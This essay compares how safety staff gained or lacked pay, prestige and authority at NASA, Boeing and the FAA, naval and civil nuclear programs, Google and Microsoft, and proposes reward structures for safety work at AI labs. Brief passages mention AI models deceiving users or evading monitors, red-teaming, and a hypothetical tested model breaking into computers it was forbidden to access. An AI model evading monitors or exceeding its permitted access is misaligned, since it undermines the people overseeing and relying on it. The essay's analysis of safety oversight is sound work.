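The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam. The Board observed that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige". It didn't back this up by comparing safety and design engineers' pay or promotions, but it described in detail how little power the safety staff had.

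NASA's programs bought safety services from the safety offices at its centers, and the shuttle program decided how much to buy. If a program pays for 40 of an office's 50 staff and then buys a quarter less, ten people need other work. Staff can see that arguing with the program might lose them work, even if nobody threatens them. The shuttle program's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had only one person on safety staff.

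One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters that included work he had advised the program on, so he was in effect reviewing his own work.

NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But during Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and said very little. The engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, which could have shown whether it was in danger. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without them. The Board thought NASA had the burden of proof backward, and that people who want to continue a dangerous operation should have to prove it safe.

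Safety staff also had too few analysts of their own, so they could either approve the program's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the program's staff nearly always had more information. Even a brilliant engineer would have struggled to earn a reputation in that job.

In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld pay more attention to prestige. System safety engineers look for hazards in a design as a whole, including those that arise when sound parts interact. NASA had placed them in its quality assurance organization, which separated them from the people designing the spacecraft. Engineers often regard quality assurance as one of the less prestigious groups. According to the paper, colleagues often stigmatized or ignored system safety engineers and sometimes ostracized them. At times one system safety engineer served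 an entire NASA center.

Their account relies partly on their own experience with NASA and on conversations with current and former safety engineers there, so some of it comes from people with a stake in the subject. But they also cite an opposing source, the Kraft report, a 1995 review of the shuttle program that recommended NASA reduce its safety and quality work and dismissed people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". An ambitious engineer who read it could reasonably have concluded that working in safety would be bad for their career.

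### How earlier reforms wore off

NASA had already tried to fix these problems twice. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress told the agency to set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential inquiry called for a safety office that was independent of NASA's programs and had direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters but never gave its head that authority, and safety staff at the centers still depended on the programs for money. Government auditors criticized this funding arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much the same arrangement in 2003.

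A review panel within the shuttle program lost its independence more gradually. As Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recount, NASA set up the panel in 1981 to examine new hazards, and its members came from the safety organizations. The shuttle program first asked to send advisers. A few years later its representatives were full members, and then they began to lead the panel. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them chaired the panel, contrary to NASA's rules. Someone proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but NASA dropped the idea after an uproar.

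The program also limited the panel to problems outside the shuttle's normal experience. Foam loss had gone on for years, so it counted as familiar and the panel didn't review it. No one had to abolish the panel to weaken it. Each request for a seat may have sounded sensible, since people who know the hardware can improve a safety review. The safety engineer's post lost much of its value over those two decades, though its formal rank would hardly have changed.

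### The independent technical authority

The Board wanted NASA to take technical decisions away from people responsible for schedules and budgets. Its main proposal was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with funding directly from headquarters and no responsibility for when the shuttle flew or what it cost. This body would

- set the technical standards
- be the only one able to grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard
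- decide which events count as anomalies
- analyze hazards across the whole shuttle
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch

This seemed necessary because there were so many waivers. The shuttle had 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for the previous ten years. The program that wanted to launch also controlled the waivers. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (quoted in Warwick, FlightGlobal).

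Foam struck a shuttle two missions before Columbia's last flight. Program managers treated the strike as a maintenance issue and approved the next launch. Under the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's proposal, engineers with no launch date to meet would have decided whether the strike was an anomaly. If it broke a technical standard, the program would have needed a waiver from them to continue. They might still have made the wrong decision, but a delay would not have counted against them.

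Unlike members of a safety office, members of a technical authority own the engineering requirements. The Board took the idea partly from Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Naval Reactors makes safety the job of its technical authority, not of a separate oversight group. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld similarly recommend independence from project management but not from engineering. Although neither source measured the effect, this arrangement could help with prestige, because a talented engineer could gain power over safety decisions without joining a group that other engineers look down on.

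The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that checks launches for the US Air Force. Its staff follow a rocket from design requirements to post-flight analysis, and give the Air Force a formal letter when they consider it ready to launch. Of its 2,200 technical staff, 70% had a master's degree or a doctorate, so this work evidently can attract highly qualified people. The Board reported that 2.9% of launches with this checking failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. It credited the checking with much of the difference, but commercial and Air Force launches may also differ in rockets, budgets and tolerance for risk.

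The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended. Program managers had reason to resist, because they would still be responsible for the schedule but would lose some of their power to meet it.

### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

In 2003 NASA also founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) to give its programs independent technical advice. Senior specialists in fields such as structures and propulsion run tests and analyses on difficult problems for programs across the agency. The center recruits engineers partly for their reputations, so joining it can confirm that someone is a leading expert, whereas a transfer to quality assurance might have looked like a step down.

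But the center only gives advice and has no general power to stop a launch. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld also criticized it early on for lacking procedures to review the safety of every program and, to their surprise, for not including system safety engineering. So NASA may have made independent engineering advice more prestigious without doing much for the specialists whose low standing had been part of the problem.

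That criticism dates from the center's first years, so it doesn't cover the center's later work. A good evaluation would count how often programs followed the center's advice, especially when doing so threatened a launch date. To learn whether working at the center helped engineers' careers, NASA could compare their later promotions with those of equally senior colleagues who stayed in the programs.

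### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees, including engineers, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA lets approved companies carry out some of its work through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing has taken part since 2009. It pays the salaries of these employees, known as unit members, but while doing FAA work they are legally separate from the company and must act independently of it.

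After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review. An expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analyzed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews, and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

Boeing had already moved management of the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some remained, particularly in decisions about salary and furlough ranking, the order in which the company would temporarily lay people off. An engineering unit member's company supervisor had authority over the member's pay and career path, and also took part in the yearly audit of the member's work for the FAA. The reorganization was also incomplete,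 as some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones.

Unit members told the panel that some leaders had treated them differently and that their assignments had been changed without their asking. The panel concluded that raising a safety concern or making a decision the company disliked could still limit career growth. The panel didn't count such cases or compare unit members' promotions with those of other engineers. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

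Retaliation through pay can be small enough to escape notice. Suppose a unit member earning $150,000 refuses to approve a part, and the supervisor later gives them a 2% raise instead of 4%, a difference of $3,000 in the first year. If the salary then grows by 3% a year either way, the loss totals about $34,000 over ten years. The supervisor can attribute the lower raise to an ordinary difference in performance, and the unit member will find it very hard to prove otherwise.

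At Boeing, managers who decided employees' evaluations, salaries and promotions might also have to investigate safety reports from their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report concerns. Many employees also distrusted the anonymous reporting system and preferred to tell their manager. This leaves them dependent on the person who controls their next promotion, though it may work well with a good manager.

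The regulator could also weaken a unit member's position. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both a unit member and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either. An engineer who risks a supervisor's displeasure by refusing an approval gains little if someone more senior then grants it.

### Specialists who lost influence

The panel also described the decline of human factors, a respected safety specialty at Boeing that studies how pilots understand and use an aircraft's controls. When Boeing developed the 757 and 767, its human factors specialists worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the panel called the company's work on flight decks at that time the gold standard. The specialists' influence eroded as Boeing reorganized, dispersed and cut staff, and moved its headquarters. By the time of the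 panel's review, Boeing was trying to rebuild the specialty. This kind of decline is easy to miss because it can happen without anyone deciding that the specialty matters less.

Some interviewees had similar concerns about Boeing's chief pilot, whose position didn't carry as much authority as the chief engineer's. They thought that whether executives listened to pilots depended on who the executives were.

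Product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022, or 5 points out of a company score of 116. That would be $50,000 of a $1.16 million award. Executives also had to complete safety training to qualify for long-term awards. With both measures, Boeing tells managers that safety is part of their job, but neither protects an engineer who delays an aircraft.

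### What has changed at Boeing since the report

The FAA administrator gave Boeing 90 days instead of the suggested six months to produce an action plan, according to a Senate Commerce Committee statement. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking each one. In one of them, the panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing company supervisors from the yearly audits.

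According to Fidelity's *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*, the FAA said in 2022 that it would extend Boeing's authorization again only if unit members could act without interference from company officials. Before the 2025 decision, a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cited continued reports of undue pressure. The FAA renewed the authorization for three years from June 2025. It had seen improvement in most areas, according to a statement quoted in AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). Its criteria included policies against interference with unit members, which a regulator can verify more easily than a supervisor's reasons for giving a small raise.

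The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly. In September 2025 it began to share this work with Boeing for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and the two issued certificates in alternating weeks. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*, this freed FAA inspectors for other work, including checking whether employees felt safe reporting problems.

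The alternating weeks made a useful experiment because the same factories produced the aircraft regardless of who signed the certificates. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) saw comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it let Boeing resume issuing all certificates for both aircraft from July 20, 2026. This is good evidence that Boeing's staff weren't passing noticeably worse aircraft while the FAA was watching closely. It is weaker evidence of what would happen to a unit member who refused a certificate in a year when deliveries were late and inspectors were busy elsewhere.

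The FAA supplemented delegation with its own work on the most difficult design questions. When it approved the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026). FAA engineers don't depend on Boeing for their raises, so the pay problem doesn't arise for the work they do themselves. The agency's announcements about the renewal and the certificates don't mention any change in who sets unit members' pay.

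### Nuclear power

The US Navy's reactor program is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's best example of safety engineers having real power. The fleet operates the ships, but an independent division of Naval Reactors sets the reactors' operating limits. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many disputes over schedules or budgets. The program records the reason for every technical requirement, so a newcomer who wants to relax one has to address that reason.

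Naval Reactors also encourages engineers to disagree. If nobody offers a minority opinion, managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves. This makes dissent part of an engineer's job, whereas members of the team assessing Columbia's damage feared ridicule from colleagues and managers. Key headquarters staff regularly rotate into field posts, which probably keeps their technical knowledge current and prevents safety work from becoming a career dead end.

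The Navy started SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, two months after the Thresher sank in 1963. A program manager who wants to change one of its requirements needs approval from both the technical authority and a separate organization that checks compliance. The Board described the program as relatively immune to budget pressure, so an engineer can refuse a request without worrying that the project will buy fewer safety services next year.

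Civilian nuclear power has formal guidance on rewards. In 1991 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency published *Safety Culture*, usually known as INSAG-4. It advises managers to praise and reward particularly good attitudes to safety. It also advises against basing incentives at power plants on production alone, because a plant earns money only while it is running and managers could then gain from postponing a necessary repair.

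Advice and regulation didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. In its own analysis, the operator blamed a management focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could have ordered the plant to shut down and had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it agreed to let the plant run until February 2002. People with the authority to stop work evidently don't always use it when stopping is expensive.

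Davis-Besse is weaker evidence about the effect of pay. Bonuses that depend on output would give managers a reason to keep a reactor running, but so would pressure from shareholders and pride in running a reliable plant. Isolating the effect of bonuses would require comparing similar plants with different incentive schemes.

### Power without standing, and standing without power

The cases have different combinations of the conditions. The entries on prestige are the least certain, because none of the inquiries surveyed engineers about who they respected.

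| Group | Independence | Authority to stop work | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's shuttle safety staff, 2003 | Weak, since the shuttle program paid for them | On paper | Low |
| Boeing's unit members, 2024 | Partial, since company supervisors influenced pay and careers | They could refuse an approval, but FAA managers sometimes overruled them | Unclear |
| NASA Engineering and Safety Center | Separate from the programs | No general power | High by design |
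| Aerospace Corporation | No schedule or cost pressure | Could withhold its letter of readiness | Probably high, given its staff's qualifications |
| Naval Reactors | Strong | Strong | Probably high |

NASA's safety staff show why a right to stop work may be useless without prestige or independence. An engineer who stops a launch needs colleagues to take the reason seriously and needs to keep their job afterward. Boeing's unit members had a much stronger right, backed by law, and the expert panel still worried that company supervisors could retaliate against them for using it.

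The NASA Engineering and Safety Center has the opposite weakness, because a program manager may listen carefully to a famous structural engineer and still be free to launch. Prestige can work well when the manager is uncertain and wants help, but it is less reliable when the manager has already decided, as Columbia's managers had when they assumed the foam strike was only a maintenance problem.

These cases can't establish which condition matters most. Naval Reactors seems to have all three, so its record doesn't show what would happen if one were missing. The Board also selected organizations for their good records. A fair test would include independent technical authorities that failed and organizations that avoided accidents without such an authority.

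### How far the comparison goes

Regulators license aircraft and nuclear plants. A new airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator or its delegates approve it, so a delegate's signature matters a great deal to Boeing. AI labs can generally release a model without such approval. A lab could give its testers a veto over releases, but its executives could take the veto away.

These industries also have mature technical standards. A waiver requires an existing rule, such as the one that a shuttle shouldn't shed debris. AI has no comparably settled standard for how often a model may deceive its users or evade a monitor. An AI safety engineer may therefore have to defend the standard as well as the finding that a model falls short of it, which requires more personal prestige than checking a part against an agreed limit.

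The Navy and AI labs also differ in their accident records. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the risk was constant, that record rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. A lab that had operated for ten years without a catastrophe could rule out, at the same confidence level, only a yearly risk above about 26%. Naval engineers can point to decades of results when someone questions whether their caution is worth it, but AI safety staff will not have a similar record for a long time.

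## The standing of security and reliability engineers in software companies

Software companies resemble AI labs more than NASA or the Navy does. They can usually release a product without a license, they change it constantly, and the people who protect it compete for pay and respect with the people who add features. Security engineers try to keep attackers out, and reliability engineers try to keep services running. Google raised the standing of reliability work mainly through hiring and working rules, while people who find security flaws gained standing more through public fame. Microsoft later made security part of every employee's performance review.

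### Where security staff start from

Developers don't seem hostile to security. Hala Assal and Sonia Chiasson surveyed 123 software developers in North America for a study published in 2019, and most took security seriously. The problems they described came largely from employers giving them too little support for it. Similarly, Ali and colleagues found that AI ethics staff had friendly coworkers who rarely acted on their advice.

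However, many people see security as frightening, confusing and dull. In a study published in 2018, Julie Haney and Wayne Lutters interviewed 28 people whose work involved promoting security and found that they had to overcome this view.

The most senior security job is usually chief information security officer. The recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles surveyed more than 250 of these officers in 2023, and only about one in 20 reported directly to the chief executive. The largest group reported to the chief information officer, who also has to deliver new systems on time. Proofpoint, a security company, surveyed 1,600 security chiefs in 2025, and 63% had experienced or seen burnout in the past year. In a survey of 400 that the internet company Nominet published in 2020, their average tenure was 26 months.

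These firms recruit security chiefs or sell to them, so they have some interest in publicizing the job's difficulties. The surveys also don't compare security chiefs with other executives, who may be just as burned out. The burnout figures therefore don't indicate low esteem as strongly as the reporting lines indicate low rank.

### How Google changed reliability work

In many companies, system administrators kept services running by hand while developers wrote the software. Google gave the administrators' job to software engineers and called it site reliability engineering, or SRE. Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice-president who coined the term, describes it in Google's *In Conversation* as the result of asking a software engineer to design an operations team.

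Google held reliability engineers to nearly the same hiring standard as product developers. According to the *Introduction* to its book on reliability engineering, 50–60% of them came through its normal hiring process for software engineers. The others had 85–99% of the skills that process required, plus expertise rare among software engineers, such as networking. Developers therefore had little reason to think that reliability engineers couldn't have got developer jobs.

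Google also limits operational work, such as answering alerts and tickets, to 50% of these engineers' time. They spend the rest writing software, partly to automate the manual work. Without the limit, a successful service would produce more and more tickets, and the team would have to keep growing to answer them. The limit probably helps careers too, because an engineer can more easily build a promotion case on a new system than on closed tickets.

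O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that Google enforces this limit by monitoring the load and sending any excess back to the product's developers. They receive the extra bugs and tickets, and may have to rejoin the on-call rotation, until the load falls to 50% or less.

Suppose eight reliability engineers each work 40 hours a week and can spend half of that time, 160 hours in total, on operations. If an unreliable service creates 220 hours of operations work a week, its developers have to do the other 60, which is one and a half full-time jobs. They can get that time back by fixing the service. In an extreme case, the reliability team can hand the whole service back to them.

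Google's engineers also agree on how much failure is acceptable. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Developers can use this allowance, called the error budget, for risky releases. If outages exhaust it, releases normally pause until the service recovers. A reliability engineer can then cite the rule instead of having to persuade a product manager that one more release would be dangerous. NASA's shuttle safety staff had no comparable automatic rule.

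Executives can still overrule such an arrangement. O'Reilly notes that sending work back succeeds when both developers and reliability staff understand why it is done. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* calls good measurement crucial because it gives different teams an objective basis for discussion. The multitask problem is milder for reliability than for preventing rare disasters because anyone can check every minute whether a service is running.

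The evidence that Google's approach raised the job's standing is weak. New Relic's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2021), a handbook from a software vendor, reports that the news site TechCrunch asked in 2016 whether reliability engineers would be "the next data scientists". LinkedIn named the role one of the most promising jobs in technology a year later. This suggests strong demand, which usually improves pay, but it doesn't show what developers thought of the reliability engineers they worked with. Google doesn't appear to publish promotion rates for the two groups. Other companies could also give their system administrators the better title without changing their work, by leaving out the hiring standard and the limit on operational work.

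### Making security researchers famous

Project Zero, a team Google announced in 2014, searches for serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Its researchers publish under their own names. One of them, Jann Horn, became known well outside his field in January 2018 for discovering Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers. Other researchers had found the same flaws independently.

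Conferences also bring attackers recognition. Barnaby Jack made cash machines dispense money on stage at the Black Hat security conference in 2010. Engineers who prevent such attacks would probably struggle to give an equally popular demonstration, because the result of their work is a cash machine that works normally.

Companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, through bug bounties. Google paid nearly $12 million to more than 600 researchers in 2024, or less than $20,000 each on average. Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in the year to June 2025, an average of about $49,000. In October 2025 Apple raised its top award to $2 million, for reporting the kind of attack that commercial spyware companies use. Few people earn close to that, and a researcher who searches for months without finding a flaw normally gets nothing.

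Companies publish the bounties they pay for finding flaws, but nobody receives one for writing code without flaws. A company would also be unwise to offer its own developers $100,000 for every serious bug they found, because some could introduce bugs deliberately to collect the money.

### Why attackers won prestige before defenders

An attack is easy to verify because the researcher's program either breaks into the computer or doesn't, and other experts can repeat the test. Often only a few people deserve credit, and the researcher can usually publish once the company has fixed the flaw. In Holmstrom's career-concerns model, a result with so little noise should greatly improve a person's reputation.

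Defenders have none of these advantages. In its July 2026 progress report, *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft announced that it had removed public access to more than 732,000 resources on its network. One of them might have been the starting point for a disastrous breach, but nobody knows which one, so the engineers who did the work can't give a talk about any breach they prevented.

Attackers and defenders also face different standards of success. An attacker needs only one hole, so defenders who close 99 of 100 still have to explain a breach if someone gets in through the last one, and even excellent defenders may be best known for their failures.

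The same differences probably favor red-teaming over monitoring in AI labs. Someone who gets a model to help with a cyberattack can show executives the transcript right away. OpenAI's attack program, GPT-Red, led to a paper with named authors. An engineer who maintains a monitor has to report how many planted attacks it caught, and colleagues may notice the monitor mainly when it raises a false alarm. An ambitious safety researcher could reasonably choose red-teaming even if the lab needed monitoring more.

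AI red-teamers have disadvantages of their own, though. Independent security researchers can buy a phone and attack it, but only people with a lab's permission can test a model before release, so the lab has more control over what testers publish. Red teams may also find problems their colleagues can't solve, because a lab may have no fix for a model's behavior as reliable as the patches that software companies use to fix most flaws.

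Automation could reduce the prestige of finding flaws. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that searches its cloud services for weaknesses, and its security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. If AI finds most flaws, people who can fix them quickly may become more valuable. So far this is only a possibility, and the best attack researchers may instead become famous for building these systems.

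### What Microsoft promised

In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated, and its April 2024 report criticized a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management, according to Quartz. By then a Russian state-sponsored group had also broken into Microsoft's own corporate email.

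Microsoft responded by changing how it judged its staff. Warren reports in *Every Microsoft employee is now being judged on their security work* that in August 2024 the company's head of human resources, Kathleen Hogan, told employees that security would be a "core priority" for everyone. Managers would consider each person's contribution to security when recommending rewards, so neglecting it could affect promotions, raises and bonuses.

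Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, separately promised in a submission to Congress to tie executives' bonuses to their security work. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that a review of that work would determine one-third of the part of their bonuses that depended on individual performance. The board's compensation committee would carry out the review and consider an independent third party's opinion.

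These measures reward everybody's security work, which could indirectly raise the status of security staff. A developer who needs something to put under "security" in a review has a reason to welcome a security engineer's advice, whereas previously that advice might only have delayed a feature.

### How much executive pay depends on security

In the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, Microsoft kept its promise about executives, but the amount was small for its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The table shows his target pay, based on the company's 2025 proxy statement, an annual report to shareholders.

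| Part of Nadella's pay | Target | What it depended on | Share tied directly to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed | None |
| Cash bonus | $7.5 million | 70% financial results, 30% individual performance | 10%, or $750,000 |
| Stock | $50 million | Growth in revenue from cloud, consumer and Xbox services, and returns to shareholders | None |

Security therefore determined about 1.25% of his target pay. The other top executives had a larger share at stake because individual performance made up half of their bonuses, and security made up a third of that half, or about 17% of the bonus. However, they too received most of their pay in stock.

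Microsoft's board gave Nadella 140% of the target for security, out of a possible 200%. This was the lowest of his three individual scores, below 160% for products and customers and 155% for culture. The security score was worth $1.05 million of a total bonus of about $9.56 million. If the board had given him zero for security, he would still have received about $8.5 million, more than his target bonus.

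A serious breach could cost Nadella much more through his stock if it drove customers away and slowed revenue growth. But as with equity at AI labs, that incentive doesn't reflect most of the harm to everyone else.

The year before, Nadella had lost more money over security, although no formula required it. He asked the board to reduce his 2024 bonus, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The cut of almost $5.5 million was more than seven times the target amount for security in 2025. A board can evidently impose a large penalty when it wants to, but Nadella had requested this one.

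Nadella's 2025 score depended heavily on effort and activity. The board credited him with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative, the security program Microsoft started in November 2023. It also cited progress in all six areas of the program, cooperation with governments, a new European security program and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Some of these are worthwhile achievements, but none measures how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did. Such figures would be a noisy measure of one year's work, which may be why the board relied on activities it could verify.

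### What Microsoft measured among its staff

By April 2025, every Microsoft employee had to define a security priority for their performance review, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). More than 50,000 had taken part in the company's security academy. Senior leaders reviewed the security program's progress every two weeks, and the board reviewed it every quarter.

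Microsoft hasn't published how many people gained or lost a promotion because of their security work. It does publish the share of employees who have completed its Trust Code course on compliance, which was 99% in April 2025 and more than 99% in July 2026. These figures don't show much, because the course is mandatory and nearly everyone would complete it whether or not they cared about security.

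A survey of engineers is more informative. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* reported that "engineering sentiment around security" had risen by 9 points since February 2024, and Microsoft treats this measure as an early sign of future results. The increase is encouraging, but employees may give more favorable answers about security when they know their managers are judging them on it. The result also concerns security in general, so engineers could have become more enthusiastic about it without gaining any respect for the security team.

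### Progress and a new breach

Microsoft set 28 objectives for its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). CIO Dive reported in April 2025 that five were close to completion and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* lists three that had reached their target, three close to completion and 12 with significant progress. The number at or near completion therefore rose from five to six in 15 months. If there were still 28 objectives, ten had yet to show significant progress. Microsoft says the work changes as new threats appear, so some targets may have become harder to reach.

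The technical results are more impressive. By July 2026, Microsoft was protecting 99.97% of user-device pairs with phishing-resistant login and had removed 1.4 million unused apps. Microsoft reported these figures itself, but they describe specific changes that would make attacks harder.

Attackers still found ways into Microsoft's products. In July 2025 they exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, a document-sharing system that customers run on their own computers, and broke into hundreds of organizations, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft had issued a patch earlier that month, but it didn't fully fix the flaws.

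The original flaws may be much older than the new performance reviews, so the attack is weak evidence of whether developers had started writing safer code. The incomplete patch is more relevant because employees produced it almost a year after Hogan's memo, but one bad patch isn't enough to tell whether patches were generally getting better or worse.

The attack happened in Microsoft's 2026 fiscal year. Nadella's cash bonus for that year rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, even though his total pay fell from $96.4 million to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, relays a claim that weak Xbox revenue reduced the bonus, but it was about $750,000 higher than the year before. The total doesn't show how the board scored his security work.

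### Did the incentives make a difference?

This evidence doesn't show that Microsoft's technical progress came from its reviews and bonuses. The company introduced them while it was also assigning thousands of engineers to security, appointing deputy security chiefs across its businesses and facing pressure from Congress. An engineer who removed an unused app in 2025 may have done so to get a good review or because a manager assigned the task. The survey's starting point was February 2024, six months before Hogan's memo, so some of the improvement may have happened before employees knew about the new reviews.

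Every Microsoft employee got the same priority at about the same time, so there is no untreated group for comparison. If Microsoft had introduced the reviews in a random half of its divisions a year before the rest, it could have compared how quickly the two groups fixed known flaws and how often their security engineers were promoted.

Later decisions about pay and staffing are ambiguous too. When Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees in October 2026, it left out security staff, which suggests that it wanted to keep them. But it also left out marketing and commercial staff, so the exclusion isn't a sign that it held security staff in special esteem.

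In November 2026 Microsoft announced extra stock for the highest-rated employees in Azure, its cloud division. Mint's *Microsoft overhauls Azure compensation model*, which describes the company's memo, mentions "exceptional impact" and intense competition in AI but not security. The extra stock increases the reward for good security work if security still counts toward the ratings. But if managers give the top ratings mainly for new features and growth, Azure's engineers have a stronger reason to put those first.

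## Reward structures that could raise the standing of safety work

A lab that wanted to make safety a better career could change its pay scales, its promotion criteria, the credits on its releases or the powers that come with a safety job. Labs have partly tried several of these. None appears to have announced that it bases performance reviews or bonuses on safety work, though a lab could do so without telling outsiders.

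The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the policies of eight developers. Its entries on risk culture list reporting channels, protection from retaliation and the names of safety teams, but include nothing about pay or promotion. The companies' published commitments are limited in other respects too. Papadatos (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

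### Equal levels and pay

The simplest change is to put safety and capabilities staff on one pay scale and give them the same chance of reaching each level. A dual ladder, which lets technical staff advance without becoming managers, would help most in small safety teams, which have few management posts. The lab could check the results by measuring the share of technical posts that safety staff hold at each level. If that share were 15% at level 5 but only 4% at level 7, the lab would have to find out why.

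Google did something similar when it hired reliability engineers to nearly the same standard as product developers. The closest example at OpenAI is its Head of Preparedness post, which it advertised at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That salary equals the top of the range OpenAI advertised for post-training researchers in June 2026. But OpenAI reportedly disbanded the preparedness team that summer, despite the high pay it had offered for the team's head.

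Equity would be the main cost of rewarding safety work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Giving 40 safety researchers that average would cost about $60 million, or 1% of the total stock compensation for the company's roughly 4,000 employees.

Equal shares would also give safety researchers an equal financial reason to dislike delays. The forum post *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* argues for the remedy in its title, and a lab could limit it to the few people whose recommendation can hold back a release. These evaluators would miss out on any rise in the share price, so to keep them as well off as their colleagues expect to be, the lab would have to pay them more cash at the start or give them shares in a broad investment fund.

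This option will probably fail if promotion panels keep asking for the kinds of evidence that only capabilities work produces. Safety staff would then get equal pay at each level but remain at lower levels.

### Scoring the decision to delay a launch

The tester in the earlier promotion example found that a new model broke into computers it was forbidden to access, and the company postponed the launch by three weeks, which cost $30 million. If one reviewer put the risk of an incident at 4% and another at 10%, they could disagree about whether the delay was worthwhile.

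Waiting to see whether an accident happens wouldn't reliably show whether a tester's warnings were correct. If a company ignored ten correct warnings, each about a flaw with an independent 10% chance of causing an incident, there would be a 35% chance that nothing went wrong, and the tester would appear to have raised ten false alarms.

A lab could instead score the decision on what people knew when they made it. Before the launch decision, the tester would write down the evidence, the estimated chance of an incident, the cost of waiting and the alternatives. Reviewers from other teams would later score this file without knowing what happened after the launch. They would also count harm to people outside the company, which in this example is another $500 million on top of the company's own $500 million. The file might look like this, with invented details:

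| Question | What the file contains | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the evidence sound? | Break-ins in 12% of trials, a result that another team reproduced, and older tests that missed the flaw | 4 |
| Was the risk estimate reasonable? | A 4–10% chance of an incident, with reasons for both ends of the range | 3 |
| Was the delay worth its cost? | $30 million against an expected loss of $40–100 million | 4 |
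| Did the tester look for a cheaper solution? | A launch without computer access, which would have removed the main feature | 3 |
| Did the warning come early enough? | One week before launch, although the test could have run a month earlier | 1 |

The tester gets 15 points out of 20, whatever happens later. Both of the original reviewers would now support the delay, because counting harm to outsiders lowers the break-even risk from 6% to 3%. The low score in the last row removes the advantage of late rescues over early prevention.

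The panel should also score a random sample of approvals, so that testers can earn credit without raising alarms. The product manager who accepted the delay should get three more weeks to meet the launch target, so that the lab doesn't punish the manager for the same good decision it rewards the tester for.

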